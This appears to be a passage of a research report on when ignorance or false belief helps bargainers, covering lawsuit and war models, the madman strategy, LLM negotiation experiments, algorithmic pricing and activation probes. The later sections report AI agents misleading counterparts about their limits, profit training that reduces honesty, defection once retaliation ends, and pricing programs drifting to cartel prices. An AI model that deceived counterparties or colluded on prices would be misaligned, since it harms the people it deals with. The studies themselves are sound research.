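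The experimenters also removed the difficulty of convincing others that one is ignorant, which Schelling took seriously. In Copenhagen, the computer told A truthfully whether B had refused to look, and B could not change his mind. In Cologne, an experimenter vouched for the proposers who lacked information. A real negotiator who claims not to have read the other side's letter may have read it, and the other side has to decide whether to believe him. These experiments therefore measure the strategic value of ignorance when others are sure of it, but provide little evidence of how often people can convince others that they are ignorant.

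It is difficult to know what participants in self-deception experiments believed, because experimenters see only stated beliefs. A participant who is about to boast may also overstate her score in private, to rehearse or to stay consistent, without acting on the figure. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, in *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), showed how readily stated beliefs follow incentives. Before a contest based on test scores, men overstated their confidence when they had an incentive to deter a rival, and both men and women understated it when they had an incentive to attract one. These statements were public, so pretence is the natural explanation.

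When people are paid for accurate private answers, pretending costs them money. The debaters' bias persisted when the researchers raised that payment tenfold, which is good evidence that they were not just repeating their side's line. A stricter test would have participants stake their own money on a decision that depends on the belief, with no audience to impress. If they bet as confidently as they talk, they use the belief when they make choices.

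## Evidence from lawsuits and international crises

The people who talked themselves into confidence before meeting an audience faced listeners who had no stake in the outcome. In a lawsuit or a war, the opponent has just as much reason to overrate their own chances, so both sides usually expect too much and reject terms that would have suited them both.

### When two optimists cannot settle

A plaintiff sues a defendant for 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. If both think she has an even chance of winning, she expects to clear 40 from a trial and he expects to lose 60, so any settlement between 40 and 60 suits them both. Now suppose that she puts her chance at p and he puts it at d. She will accept 100p − 10 or more, and he will pay 100d + 10 or less. They can settle only if

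100(p − d) ≤ 20.

If the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's, no settlement satisfies both. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, traces the general rule to a 1982 model by Steven Shavell, in which a trial occurs if the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by at least their combined legal costs.

Up to that point, optimism can benefit the side that holds it. The table is an original calculation that assumes her true chance of winning is one half and that the two sides settle at the midpoint of the range acceptable to both. Each error is an overestimate of the holder's own case.

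| Plaintiff's error, defendant's error (points) | Acceptable range | She receives | He pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 40 to 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 20, 0 | 60 only | 60 | 60 |
| 10, 10 | 50 only | 50 | 50 |
| 20, 20 | none | 40 on average | 60 on average |

A plaintiff who is 20 points too hopeful gains 10 from an accurate defendant who knows her estimate. But each litigant's most profitable error is 20 points minus the other's, so any pair of errors that adds up to 20 is stable, and a slightly larger total sends them to court. Unlike the two firms that overrated demand, whose profits fell gradually as their errors grew, the litigants lose nothing until the settlement range vanishes, and then each loses 10.

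Landeo describes a 2002 model by Farmer and Pecorino in which optimism acts as a commitment device for whoever receives a settlement offer. With the numbers above, a defendant's single final offer would be 40 to an accurate plaintiff and 60 to one he knows is 20 points too optimistic. Trials also become more common in their model, which combines optimism with private information.

### The motorcycle case

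In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), students bargained over a claim based on a real accident in Texas. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that a judge had also read them and chosen an award, which would apply if they failed to settle. The students did not learn until the end that the award was $30,560.

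Each pair had six rounds of five minutes. At the end of each round, both sides made sealed offers. If the offers overlapped, the two sides settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The other side never saw the guess, so students had nothing to gain by bluffing.

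Earlier experiments had found that pairs whose guesses differed more settled less often, but that could have been because quarrelsome people both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. The 1995 experiment therefore varied when students learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who knew before reading the testimony, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned only after reading and guessing. Both groups had the same roles and incentives while bargaining, so the difference must come from how they had read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this and related experiments and conclude that the bias causes breakdowns and arises because people evaluate information selectively.

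In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that plaintiffs' guesses in this series were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. They then tried to remove the bias in 98 business students, using the same case. Half the pairs first read that litigants often overlook weaknesses in their case, then listed the weaknesses in their own.

| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
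|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions told students that judges tend to disappoint people in their position, which may have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted. Even so, the exercise made both sides better off on average, because they wasted less on fees. Just telling people about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment, where they expected it in their opponent but thought themselves immune. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, a theoretical paper, also attributes breakdown to bargainers who make an offer without realising that their sense of fairness is skewed.

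Divergent guesses probably don't explain every failure to settle. In pairs that never settled, the guesses were $41,800 apart on average, but holding out to the end cost the two sides $50,000 together. By Shavell's rule, the average failing pair had room for a deal at the start. That room shrank as the fees mounted, since nobody could recover money already spent, and by the last round little or nothing was left to save. These pairs must also have held out early on, either because each side hoped the other would give way or because the offers seemed unfair. Loewenstein favours the unfairness explanation. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, he says that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair.

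Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment with participants bargaining through computers. As in 1995, participants who knew their role before reading the case materials settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian comparison, which measures how far new data should shift belief between rival hypotheses, moved most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, because the effect was in the same direction and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of it. The bias seems to exist, but the 1995 gap between 28 and 6 per cent probably overstates its effect on settlement.

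Other experiments have found similar results. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that laboratory strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair wage were more biased. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2011), in *Gambling for the Upper Hand*, found that less predictable courts led to fewer settlements, even though a riskier trial should make cautious people more willing to settle. They attribute this to self-serving bias, which unpredictable courts leave more room for.

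### Lawyers and school boards

Professional training does not seem to remove the bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who were randomly assigned to speak for the government, speak for the defendant or sit as judge in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. After the argument, the students predicted anonymously how the real court would rule. More than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates, and the judges were in between. Most of the students had known their role for only about 40 minutes. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

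Nobody knew the true odds, but Spamann points out that the two groups of students could not both have been right. The students also had nothing to gain from optimism, because the argument was over. This makes the bias look like a by-product of preparing one side of a case, as it may have been for the debaters in the previous section. Practising lawyers' predictions also favour their own clients, but that evidence is weaker because lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

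The best-known field evidence comes from pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where negotiators argue from salaries in comparable districts. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, asked union leaders and board presidents which districts were comparable to their own. The unions listed districts with higher salaries than the boards did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more in pay. David Autor (2006) notes in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the answers may have been strategic, and that some third factor may explain both the lists and the strikes. For example, a history of bad relations in a district could lead to both slanted lists and strikes.

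### Optimism and war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made a similar argument about war in *The Causes of War* (1973). He held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting has brought them to agree. This is mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do so well if bargaining breaks down that they cannot both be right. If two countries dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10, no division satisfies both if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 per cent.

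In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that two leaders who reason well from the same information should reach the same estimate of who is likely to win a war. If they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't, and they could avoid the war by sharing it. But Fearon argued that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, because the stronger side gets better terms, so neither believes the other. Proving strength can also reveal military plans. Russian leaders underrated Japan before the war of 1904, but Japan could not have corrected them without showing how it meant to fight.

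In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found a difficulty with the idea that mutual optimism causes war. They assume that both leaders start from the same beliefs (a common prior) and differ only because of what each has learned since, and that war requires both sides to choose it.

In an example made up for this report, two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Each country has a strong or a weak army, with equal probability, and knows only its own. A strong army always beats a weak one, and equal armies have even chances. Either country can insist on splitting the territory 50–50. A strong country expects to win three times in four, so it values war at 65. If both are strong, their estimated chances of winning add up to 150 per cent, and both seem to prefer war. But a weak country would get at most 40 from fighting, so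 it always takes the split. An enemy who agrees to fight must therefore be strong, and war against a strong enemy is worth only 40. Both countries work this out and accept the split. Fey and Ramsay prove that, under their assumptions, two leaders who both know that war is wasteful cannot both knowingly choose it out of optimism.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the result depends on assuming that either side can impose peace on its own. In the usual crisis model, a country that dislikes the terms offered can attack whether or not the other side wants war.

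Suppose one of the two countries knows whether its own army is strong or weak, and the other does not. The two cases are equally likely, and the uninformed country would win a war 20 per cent of the time against a strong army and 80 per cent of the time against a weak one. War costs each side 10, so the informed country will give up as much as 30 of the 100 at stake if it is strong and 90 if it is weak. The uninformed country can demand 30 and always get it. If it demands 90, it gets 90 half the time and otherwise fights a strong enemy for an expected 10, an average of 50. So it demands 90, and war breaks out half the time. Just before the demand, it rightly puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, and a strong enemy rightly puts its own at 80 per cent. After the costs of war, they expect 40 and 70 from fighting, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both.

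Slantchev and Tarar's assumption fits most wars better, and also lawsuits, since either party can insist on a trial. But war occurs in this example because the uninformed country takes a reasonable gamble and loses, not because it holds a false belief. The example allows only one demand. If the uninformed country could ask for less after a refusal, a weak enemy would also have a reason to refuse and wait for better terms.

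Mistaken leaders can go to war even under Fey and Ramsay's rules if they have no common prior. If each is convinced that he would win three times in four and thinks the other's confidence is foolish, neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight. Both then choose a war that they expect to be worth 65 but is actually worth 40. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modelled wars of this kind in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), in which fighting gradually brings the two sides' beliefs together. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues found that players of a simulated conflict overrated their prospects and that the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Johnson and Fowler's evolutionary model predicts this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the attackers benefited.

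### Optimism about the bargaining itself

A negotiator can also be too optimistic about how much bargaining power he will have later in the talks. The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed that two such negotiators need not delay agreement. In his *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), two players divide 1 unit of money. In each round, one of them is picked at random to make an offer. If the other refuses, they go on to the next round, when the money is worth less to both. Each player overestimates his own chance of being picked.

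Suppose two sides are bargaining over a sum of 1. Each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of making the offer in any round, and money loses a tenth of its value per round. In the last round, whoever makes the offer can keep everything, so each side expects 0.75. One round earlier, this prospect is worth 0.675 to each. Together they want 1.35, which is more than the sum available, so they wait. The total they want is 1.215 two rounds before the end and about 1.09 three rounds before. Four rounds before the end it is about 0.98, and they can agree. With five or more rounds they agree in the first, because the total stays below 1 in all earlier rounds.

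Optimism about getting to make offers stops mattering because making an offer is worth little when the other player is stubborn. When many rounds remain, each player knows that the other expects to make offers later and will hold out for nearly as much as he would get by proposing himself. Yildiz proves that players agree immediately if they will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough.

This result does not apply to the litigants, who disagree about what a court would award. Bargaining does not change what each expects from going to trial, and Yildiz's game has no such outside option. His *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) shows that delay returns if the players expect to learn. Each holds out because he expects events to prove him right and persuade the other, and very patient players can wait a long time. Many real disputes look like this. A plaintiff may wait for documents that she is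 sure will embarrass the defendant, and a government may wait for its next offensive.

### The madman strategy

Schelling thought that real stubbornness or disbelief could protect someone from threats, and Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence concerned threats that no sane leader would carry out. A leader who seems mad might be both harder to threaten and more believable when making such threats. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg discussed the idea in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", with Hitler as his main example. According to Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon called it the madman theory and wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war.

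In October 1969, Nixon tried to seem dangerously irrational. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) describes how he secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces and sent armed bombers toward the Soviet Union. He hoped to frighten Soviet leaders into putting pressure on North Vietnam, but they didn't. Nixon was feigning, so the episode is a test of a bluff. The test is unclear because he attached no explicit demand to the alert.

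In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), Roseanne McManus compares leaders more systematically. She distinguishes leaders who have extreme preferences but seem to reason normally from leaders who seem not to weigh consequences at all, and madness about a single issue from madness in general. She argues that extreme preferences on one issue help most in coercing others, and illustrates this with Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi. Such a leader need not believe anything false, since he only has to care more about, say, one province than others think reasonable. His demands also have a visible limit, which gives the other side a reason to concede.

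McManus's statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), covers many more leaders. She finds that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence, meaning that it does not keep other states from starting disputes and may encourage them. In crises already under way, it is sometimes harmful too, though it may help under certain conditions. These are correlations, and leaders don't acquire such reputations at random. A leader who keeps picking fights will look mad and have many enemies, even if his reputation has no effect.

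Joshua Schwartz avoided this problem in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) by running five survey experiments in which he chose which leader seemed mad. Perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign opponents, but their own public disliked it enough that the strategy might not help them overall. The respondents read about an invented leader and had nothing at stake, so the size of either effect in a real crisis is uncertain.

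Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge give the best explanation for the poor record in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020). The target may not notice the signal or may not believe it. If it does believe the leader is mad, it may see no point in conceding, because it has little reason to trust a madman's promise to stop there. Parfit's father avoided this last problem because he only wanted the robber to leave. In *The Limits of Madman Theory* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, McManus warned that unpredictability could hurt Donald Trump's foreign policy.

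### False belief, private information or bluff

Suppose a plaintiff says her chances of winning are 50 per cent, the defendant says they are 20, and the case goes to trial. The defendant may be deceiving himself, he may have read a document she hasn't seen, just as the strong country knew its own army, or he may expect to lose and be understating her chances in the hope of a cheap settlement. An outsider sees the same refusal to settle in all three cases. In the motorcycle experiments, the researchers could distinguish these explanations only because they gave both sides identical evidence and collected their guesses in private.

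Trial results give a little evidence about why cases fail to settle. If the defendant has private information, as in Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model of settlement, the cases that reach court tend to be those in which he knows he is strong. With the numbers from the crisis example, plaintiffs would win only 20 per cent of trials. George Priest and Benjamin Klein predicted in 1984 that plaintiffs would win about half if both sides make unbiased errors and have equal amounts at stake. But the rate can also be near half if both sides overrate their own chances by the same amount, so win rates cannot distinguish self-serving bias from ordinary error.

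The records also leave out cases where a false belief helps its holder. According to Babcock and colleagues, around 5 per cent of disputes entering the American court system reach trial. If a plaintiff's obvious overconfidence gets her a settlement of 60 instead of 50, her case looks like any other settlement. Likewise, when a government gives way to a deluded neighbour, there is no war for historians to explain. Studies of trials and wars therefore show the harm from false beliefs much better than any benefit.

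Private records can sometimes settle what a leader believed. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006) uses captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials to describe the Iraqi leadership before the American invasion of 2003. Saddam Hussein falsely believed that France and Russia would prevent an invasion. He also had private information that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. According to one of his closest associates, he also bluffed, refusing to remove all doubt about the weapons because doing so might encourage Israel to attack. In 2002, foreign governments had to infer the false belief, the private information and the bluff from the same behaviour.

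## Experiments with AI agents that bargain and compete

Researchers who experiment on AI agents write the agents' instructions, so they know what information each side has. In 2026, several groups used such experiments to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, bargain better when they know more.

### Haggling over rice and salt

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain as buyer and seller over a cheap product, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's limit is the price at which it can always buy rice elsewhere, and the seller's limit is the lower price at which it can always sell elsewhere. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never reach a deal, both get nothing.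 The gap between the two limits is the surplus, and the trade price determines how they share it.

For rice, the seller's limit ranges from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. Each agent knows its own limit, and the experimenters varied whether it also knew the other's exact limit or only the range. They ran five models through 320 negotiations each, 80 for every combination of knowledge. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus in per cent. The seller got nearly all of the rest, since at least 97 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal.

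| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 70 | 32 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 69 | 35 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 66 | 37 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 59 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 58 | 35 | 40 |

When the seller knew the buyer's limit, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer took 70 per cent of the surplus if it did not know the seller's limit and 52 per cent if it did. When the seller did not know the buyer's limit, the buyer took 53 per cent if it was also uninformed and 32 per cent if it was informed. Being uninformed helped both buyers and sellers for every model in the table, although the smallest model's buyer gained only 2 percentage points against an informed seller. If these agents could choose whether to learn the other's limit, each would do better to refuse, whatever the other did. Two Claude agents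 that both refused would split the surplus almost evenly, as they did when each knew the other's limit.

Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite. An informed seller can make a final offer just below the buyer's limit, and the buyer should accept it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat their result as a reversal of this prediction, but their experiment is a looser test of the theory than that implies, because the classic results concern final offers or offers made in turn. When both sides name a price at once, many splits can be equilibria, as in the Copenhagen game, where neither player saw the other's demand. Still, the theory gives no reason for the informed side to do so consistently badly.

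### Schelling's effect or splitting the difference

Schelling argued that an ignorant bargainer can gain because the other side knows of the ignorance and realises that only it can prevent a breakdown. The experiment met this condition, since an informed seller's instructions stated that the buyer did not know its limit and had only a range to go on. The informed agents may therefore have conceded for the reason Schelling gave.

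A much simpler explanation fits the numbers about as well. Suppose that each agent pays no attention to what the other knows. It opens with the most favourable price that the other might accept, and the two then meet halfway. The table works this out for rice when both limits are in the middle of their ranges, at $1.65 for the seller and $2.55 for the buyer. (This is an original calculation.)

| | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | They settle at | Buyer's share |
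|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | $1.65 | $2.55 | $2.10 | 50% |
| Only the seller knows | $1.20 | $2.55 | $1.875 | 75% |
| Only the buyer knows | $1.65 | $3.00 | $2.325 | 25% |
| Neither knows | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 52, 70, 32 and 53 per cent. In this account, knowledge hurts an agent by making its first offer more modest. The informed seller knows that the buyer won't pay $3.00, so doesn't ask for it, while the uninformed buyer offers $1.20 in case the seller would take it. Psychologists call the influence of a first number on the final one anchoring.

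In one of the paper's sample dialogues, neither side knew the other's limit. A Claude Opus 4.7 buyer offered $1.50 for a loaf of bread, and the seller asked $3.20. In the private notes they wrote before each message, the agents said they were opening at the extremes to anchor the negotiation. They settled at $2.30, five cents below the midpoint of their first offers. In another dialogue, a buyer knew that the seller would take $3.03 for a pack of bottled water but opened at $3.50. The uninformed seller asked $4.75, and they settled at $4.10. In all five dialogues that the paper reproduces from the untrained models in the table, the final price is within ten cents of the midpoint between the first two offers. This is a small sample, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues picked most of the dialogues to illustrate extremes of honesty and trust.

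If anchoring is the right explanation, ignorance has no strategic value of its own here, because an informed seller could get the same result by asking for $3.00. A clean test would give some agents an uninformed opponent but tell them it was informed. Schelling's effect would then disappear, as it did in Copenhagen when the other player was unaware of the ignorance, while anchoring would remain. The experiment had no such condition, so Schelling's effect may also contribute, though anchoring explains the pattern without it.

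Miceli-Barone and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. In discussing honesty, they say that deceptive informed agents led credulous uninformed ones to concede, but their figures show that the uninformed side did better. In their conclusion, they say that the informed side's misleading claims failed to move the price, while nobody questioned the uninformed side's opening offer. The second explanation fits the figures.

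Informed agents typically misled without quite lying. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models under test, rated how honest each agent was about its limit on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. Despite their private information and bluffing, they got the worse half of the deal.

### Knowing what the other side wants

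Knowing the other side's priorities might be more useful to an agent. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side cared about some terms more than others. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a particular colour should be able to get a higher price by offering it.

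Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each row of the table gives the average result of 100 trials, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
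| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain. The gain came from the seller's response to the list, not from the buyer's ignorance, because the buyer did just as well against an informed seller when it was informed too.

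Informed agents usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the talks, as shown in the reasoning that the model wrote before each offer. But the sellers moved their offers toward what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. When they gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of what it was when the buyer gave way. The final price depended far more on the first price either side proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

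Cosentino and colleagues also had agents state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among informed pairs, this raised the share of failed talks from 13 to 20 per cent and didn't make the deals measurably more efficient. The individual proposals were sensible, but the agents didn't connect them from one turn to the next.

The main experiments used one model, Qwen3-235B, which is older than most of the models in the haggling study. Still, both studies suggest that when knowing more hurts these agents, it is because they use the knowledge badly. Ada, by contrast, lost in Chicken because Ben could count on her to use her knowledge well.

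### Training agents for profit

Training an agent to earn more might fix a weakness in how it uses information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, using two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward behavior that earns a higher reward, which here was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

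A trained seller that knew the buyer's limit faced an untrained buyer that did not know the seller's. The seller raised the average price by 35 per cent of the surplus under one version and 47 per cent under the other. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The same buyer had averaged 63 per cent of the surplus against the untrained seller, so its advantage from being uninformed had depended on a weak opponent.

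The trained seller's profit rose by less than its prices, because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 percentage points under one version and 28 under the other. Its honesty score also fell, by 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. Under the first version, its prices rose about as much when it didn't know the buyer's limit as when it did, so it seems to have learned to ask for more in general. The buyer was also easy to beat, because it would pay more than a product was worth to it.

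Training the buyer had a more specific effect. The researchers trained a fully informed buyer against an uninformed seller, and in that situation it lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the surplus, compared with 12 to 31 per cent in the other situations. Its honesty fell by 0.35 on the same scale.

The researchers then trained one model to play both roles against itself. The results favoured the seller, and more talks failed. With the second algorithm, when only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the seller's share rose by 15 percentage points and the buyer's fell by 22. Together they captured 83 per cent of the available surplus, down from 90 per cent before training.

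The reward had no term for honesty, so the drop came from the pursuit of profit alone. Most of the change was in the offers. In one negotiation over salt, the trained agents exchanged the same bland pleasantries as the untrained ones, but the seller asked $7.00 and the buyer paid $6.50, when it could have bought the salt elsewhere for $6.17. Behaviour alone does not show whether training like this changes what a model represents as true or only what it asks for. Finding out requires measurements inside the model.

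### Chicken, demands and the threat of retaliation

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games, most for ten rounds or more. In Chicken, 20 of the 25 held course in fewer than 9 per cent of rounds. With the payoffs from the first section, a driver who always holds course against an opponent that yields 91 per cent of the time averages 3.64, compared with 2.82 for one who always yields. A driver facing such models can get most of the first-mover payoff just by holding course, without a binding device or a false belief. Two of these models also do well against each other, because they usually both yield and get 3 each.

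Affonso's models also played a demand game like the one in Copenhagen, in which each player chose its demand without seeing the other's. Average demands ranged from 32 to 51 out of 100, depending on the model. Most models asked for less than an equal split, and two agents that each ask for 40 leave 20 unclaimed. How cooperative a model was in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded.

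Some models did respond to the prospect of retaliation. In ten-round games where a player can profit by cheating a cooperative partner, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when the partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini's cooperation apparently depended on the threat of punishment more than Claude's did.

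The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, so each one's figures are rough. The games were described only by their options and payoffs. Models may yield less readily when spending a customer's money, or more readily if the opponent shows that it can't back down. In these three studies the experimenters decided what each agent knew, and no agent could decline information or visibly commit itself before play.

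### Pricing programs that misread the market

Many sellers use much simpler programs, which estimate from past sales how customers respond to price and then choose the price that looks most profitable. Errors in these estimates can raise profits. Berman and Heller's careless analyst made such an error by overlooking that the staff offered discounts on slow days. In their example, each firm's sales equal 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. Suppose that a discount of 5 raises sales by 5, but that sales would otherwise be 1 below average on slow days and 1 above average on busy ones. The analyst then sees a rise of only 3 and concludes that customers are 60 per cent as sensitive to price as they really are.

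If both firms make this mistake, they charge 25 instead of 17. Each then earns three quarters of the 500 it could earn if they agreed to charge 50. The same kind of error hurts both firms when they compete through advertising that takes customers from each other, because each overestimates what its advertising achieves and spends too much.

A program that ignores its rivals' prices can make the same mistake without any involvement by the staff. Take the same two firms, and suppose that firm 1's program tries various prices while firm 2's price stays fixed. Each increase of 1 in firm 1's price reduces its sales by 1, and the program estimates this correctly. If both programs work this way, they settle at the competitive price of about 17. But if firm 2's price happens to rise and fall with firm 1's, an increase of 1 appears to reduce firm 1's sales by only 0.2, because the rival's price has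 risen too. The program then underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price and charges 50, the price that a cartel would choose. Firm 2's program does the same. Each firm's sales fit its program's wrong model exactly, as long as the two prices keep moving together.

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, prove that prices can come to move together on their own. In their model, firms first set independent random prices for a period. Each firm then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales and charges the price that looks best on that curve. If the firms' average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, every firm's price ends up above it. With two firms, this happens for at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages. Cooper and others (2015) had shown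 only that such prices could persist once firms reached them.

The size of the increase depends on where the firms start. Baek and colleagues analyze the case where all firms start from the same average price, with very little variation and a long time to adjust. If that average is below the competitive price or above the cartel price, the firms end up at the cartel price. If it is in between, they stay where they are. Simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, with varied apartments and customers, also produced prices above the competitive level.

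These programs don't threaten or punish each other, unlike the programs that Calvano and colleagues described in 2020, which learned by trial and error to charge high prices and to punish a rival that undercut them. Neither program needs to know about the other's error, whereas in Heller and Winter's theory a firm benefits from a false belief because its rival recognises it and adapts.

This advantage may not be reliable. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that add small random changes to their prices. Because one seller's random changes are independent of another's, a seller that keeps making them learns how customers really respond to its own price. But if the changes shrink too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere. In three simulations with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, one near the cartel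 price and one in between.

Wu and Zeevi argue that the seller whose prices vary most learns the most and earns more than the others, so each seller has a reason to experiment more than its rivals. Once they all experiment constantly, prices return to the competitive level, and each seller also loses some revenue to the experiments. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices avoids this loss. It earns the competitive profit whether or not its rivals do the same, while a seller that ignores them always earns less, so a seller that can choose between the two methods does better to track its rivals.

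This seems to contradict Berman and Heller, whose careless firm earns more than a careful one against any rival. The difference is whether the firm's own data can expose the error. In Berman and Heller's example, staff keep offering discounts on slow days, so the analyst's figures stay wrong as long as nobody checks how the staff choose the days. In Wu and Zeevi's market, every random price change gives the firm evidence against its wrong estimate. He and Libgober similarly concluded that, in general, a profitable false belief lasts only if its holder's evidence can't contradict it.

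A firm may also have reasons to avoid such tests. Wu and Zeevi note that collecting competitors' prices can be costly or impossible, and that an opaque algorithm gives a seller plausible deniability if regulators suspect it of colluding. A seller that kept running a program it knew worked by overestimating customers' patience would have a harder time explaining itself than one that had never tested its program. According to Wu and Zeevi, evidence from real markets is still sparse, so it isn't clear how often firms profit from such errors or how long the errors last.

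## Measurements inside trained systems: bluffing or false belief

Training led the small bargaining model to demand more, but it may have either left the model's estimate of what the other side would pay accurate or distorted it. In the terms used for Ada and Ben, the first is a bluff and the second a false belief. Researchers can tell them apart by recording what happens inside a program.

### How a probe works

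A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe for hand strength in poker, a researcher records the activations at one layer in thousands of hands, labels each hand as strong or weak, and fits a simple formula that predicts the label. The usual choice is

P(strong) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

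where h is the list of activations, and the fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b. The network itself does not change. The researcher then tries the formula on hands that played no part in the fitting. A linear probe like this one only adds up weighted activations, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work of estimating hand strength.

Suppose an agent raises with a weak hand. If it is bluffing, the probe should classify the hand as weak. If it has a false belief, the probe should classify the hand as strong, and the agent's later choices should also suit a strong hand, because a false belief, as defined here, is one that the agent uses.

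A badly designed probe can miss a false belief. Suppose a pricing program overestimates demand by 3, so that its activations encode 15 when true demand is 12, and 13 when it is 10. A probe fitted to the true figures would learn to subtract 3 and give the right answer every time. The researcher can expose the error by fitting the probe on something the program is unlikely to get wrong, such as facts unrelated to the competition, and then applying it to demand. Fitting the probe on the same program before the competitive training would also work, as long as the training does not change how the network encodes its estimates.

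### Poker programs that bluff

In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two programs against each other in a simplified poker game. Each player has one private card, and one shared card appears between two rounds of betting. One program used reinforcement learning to estimate how much each action would earn. The other repeatedly calculated which actions would have been better and shifted toward them.

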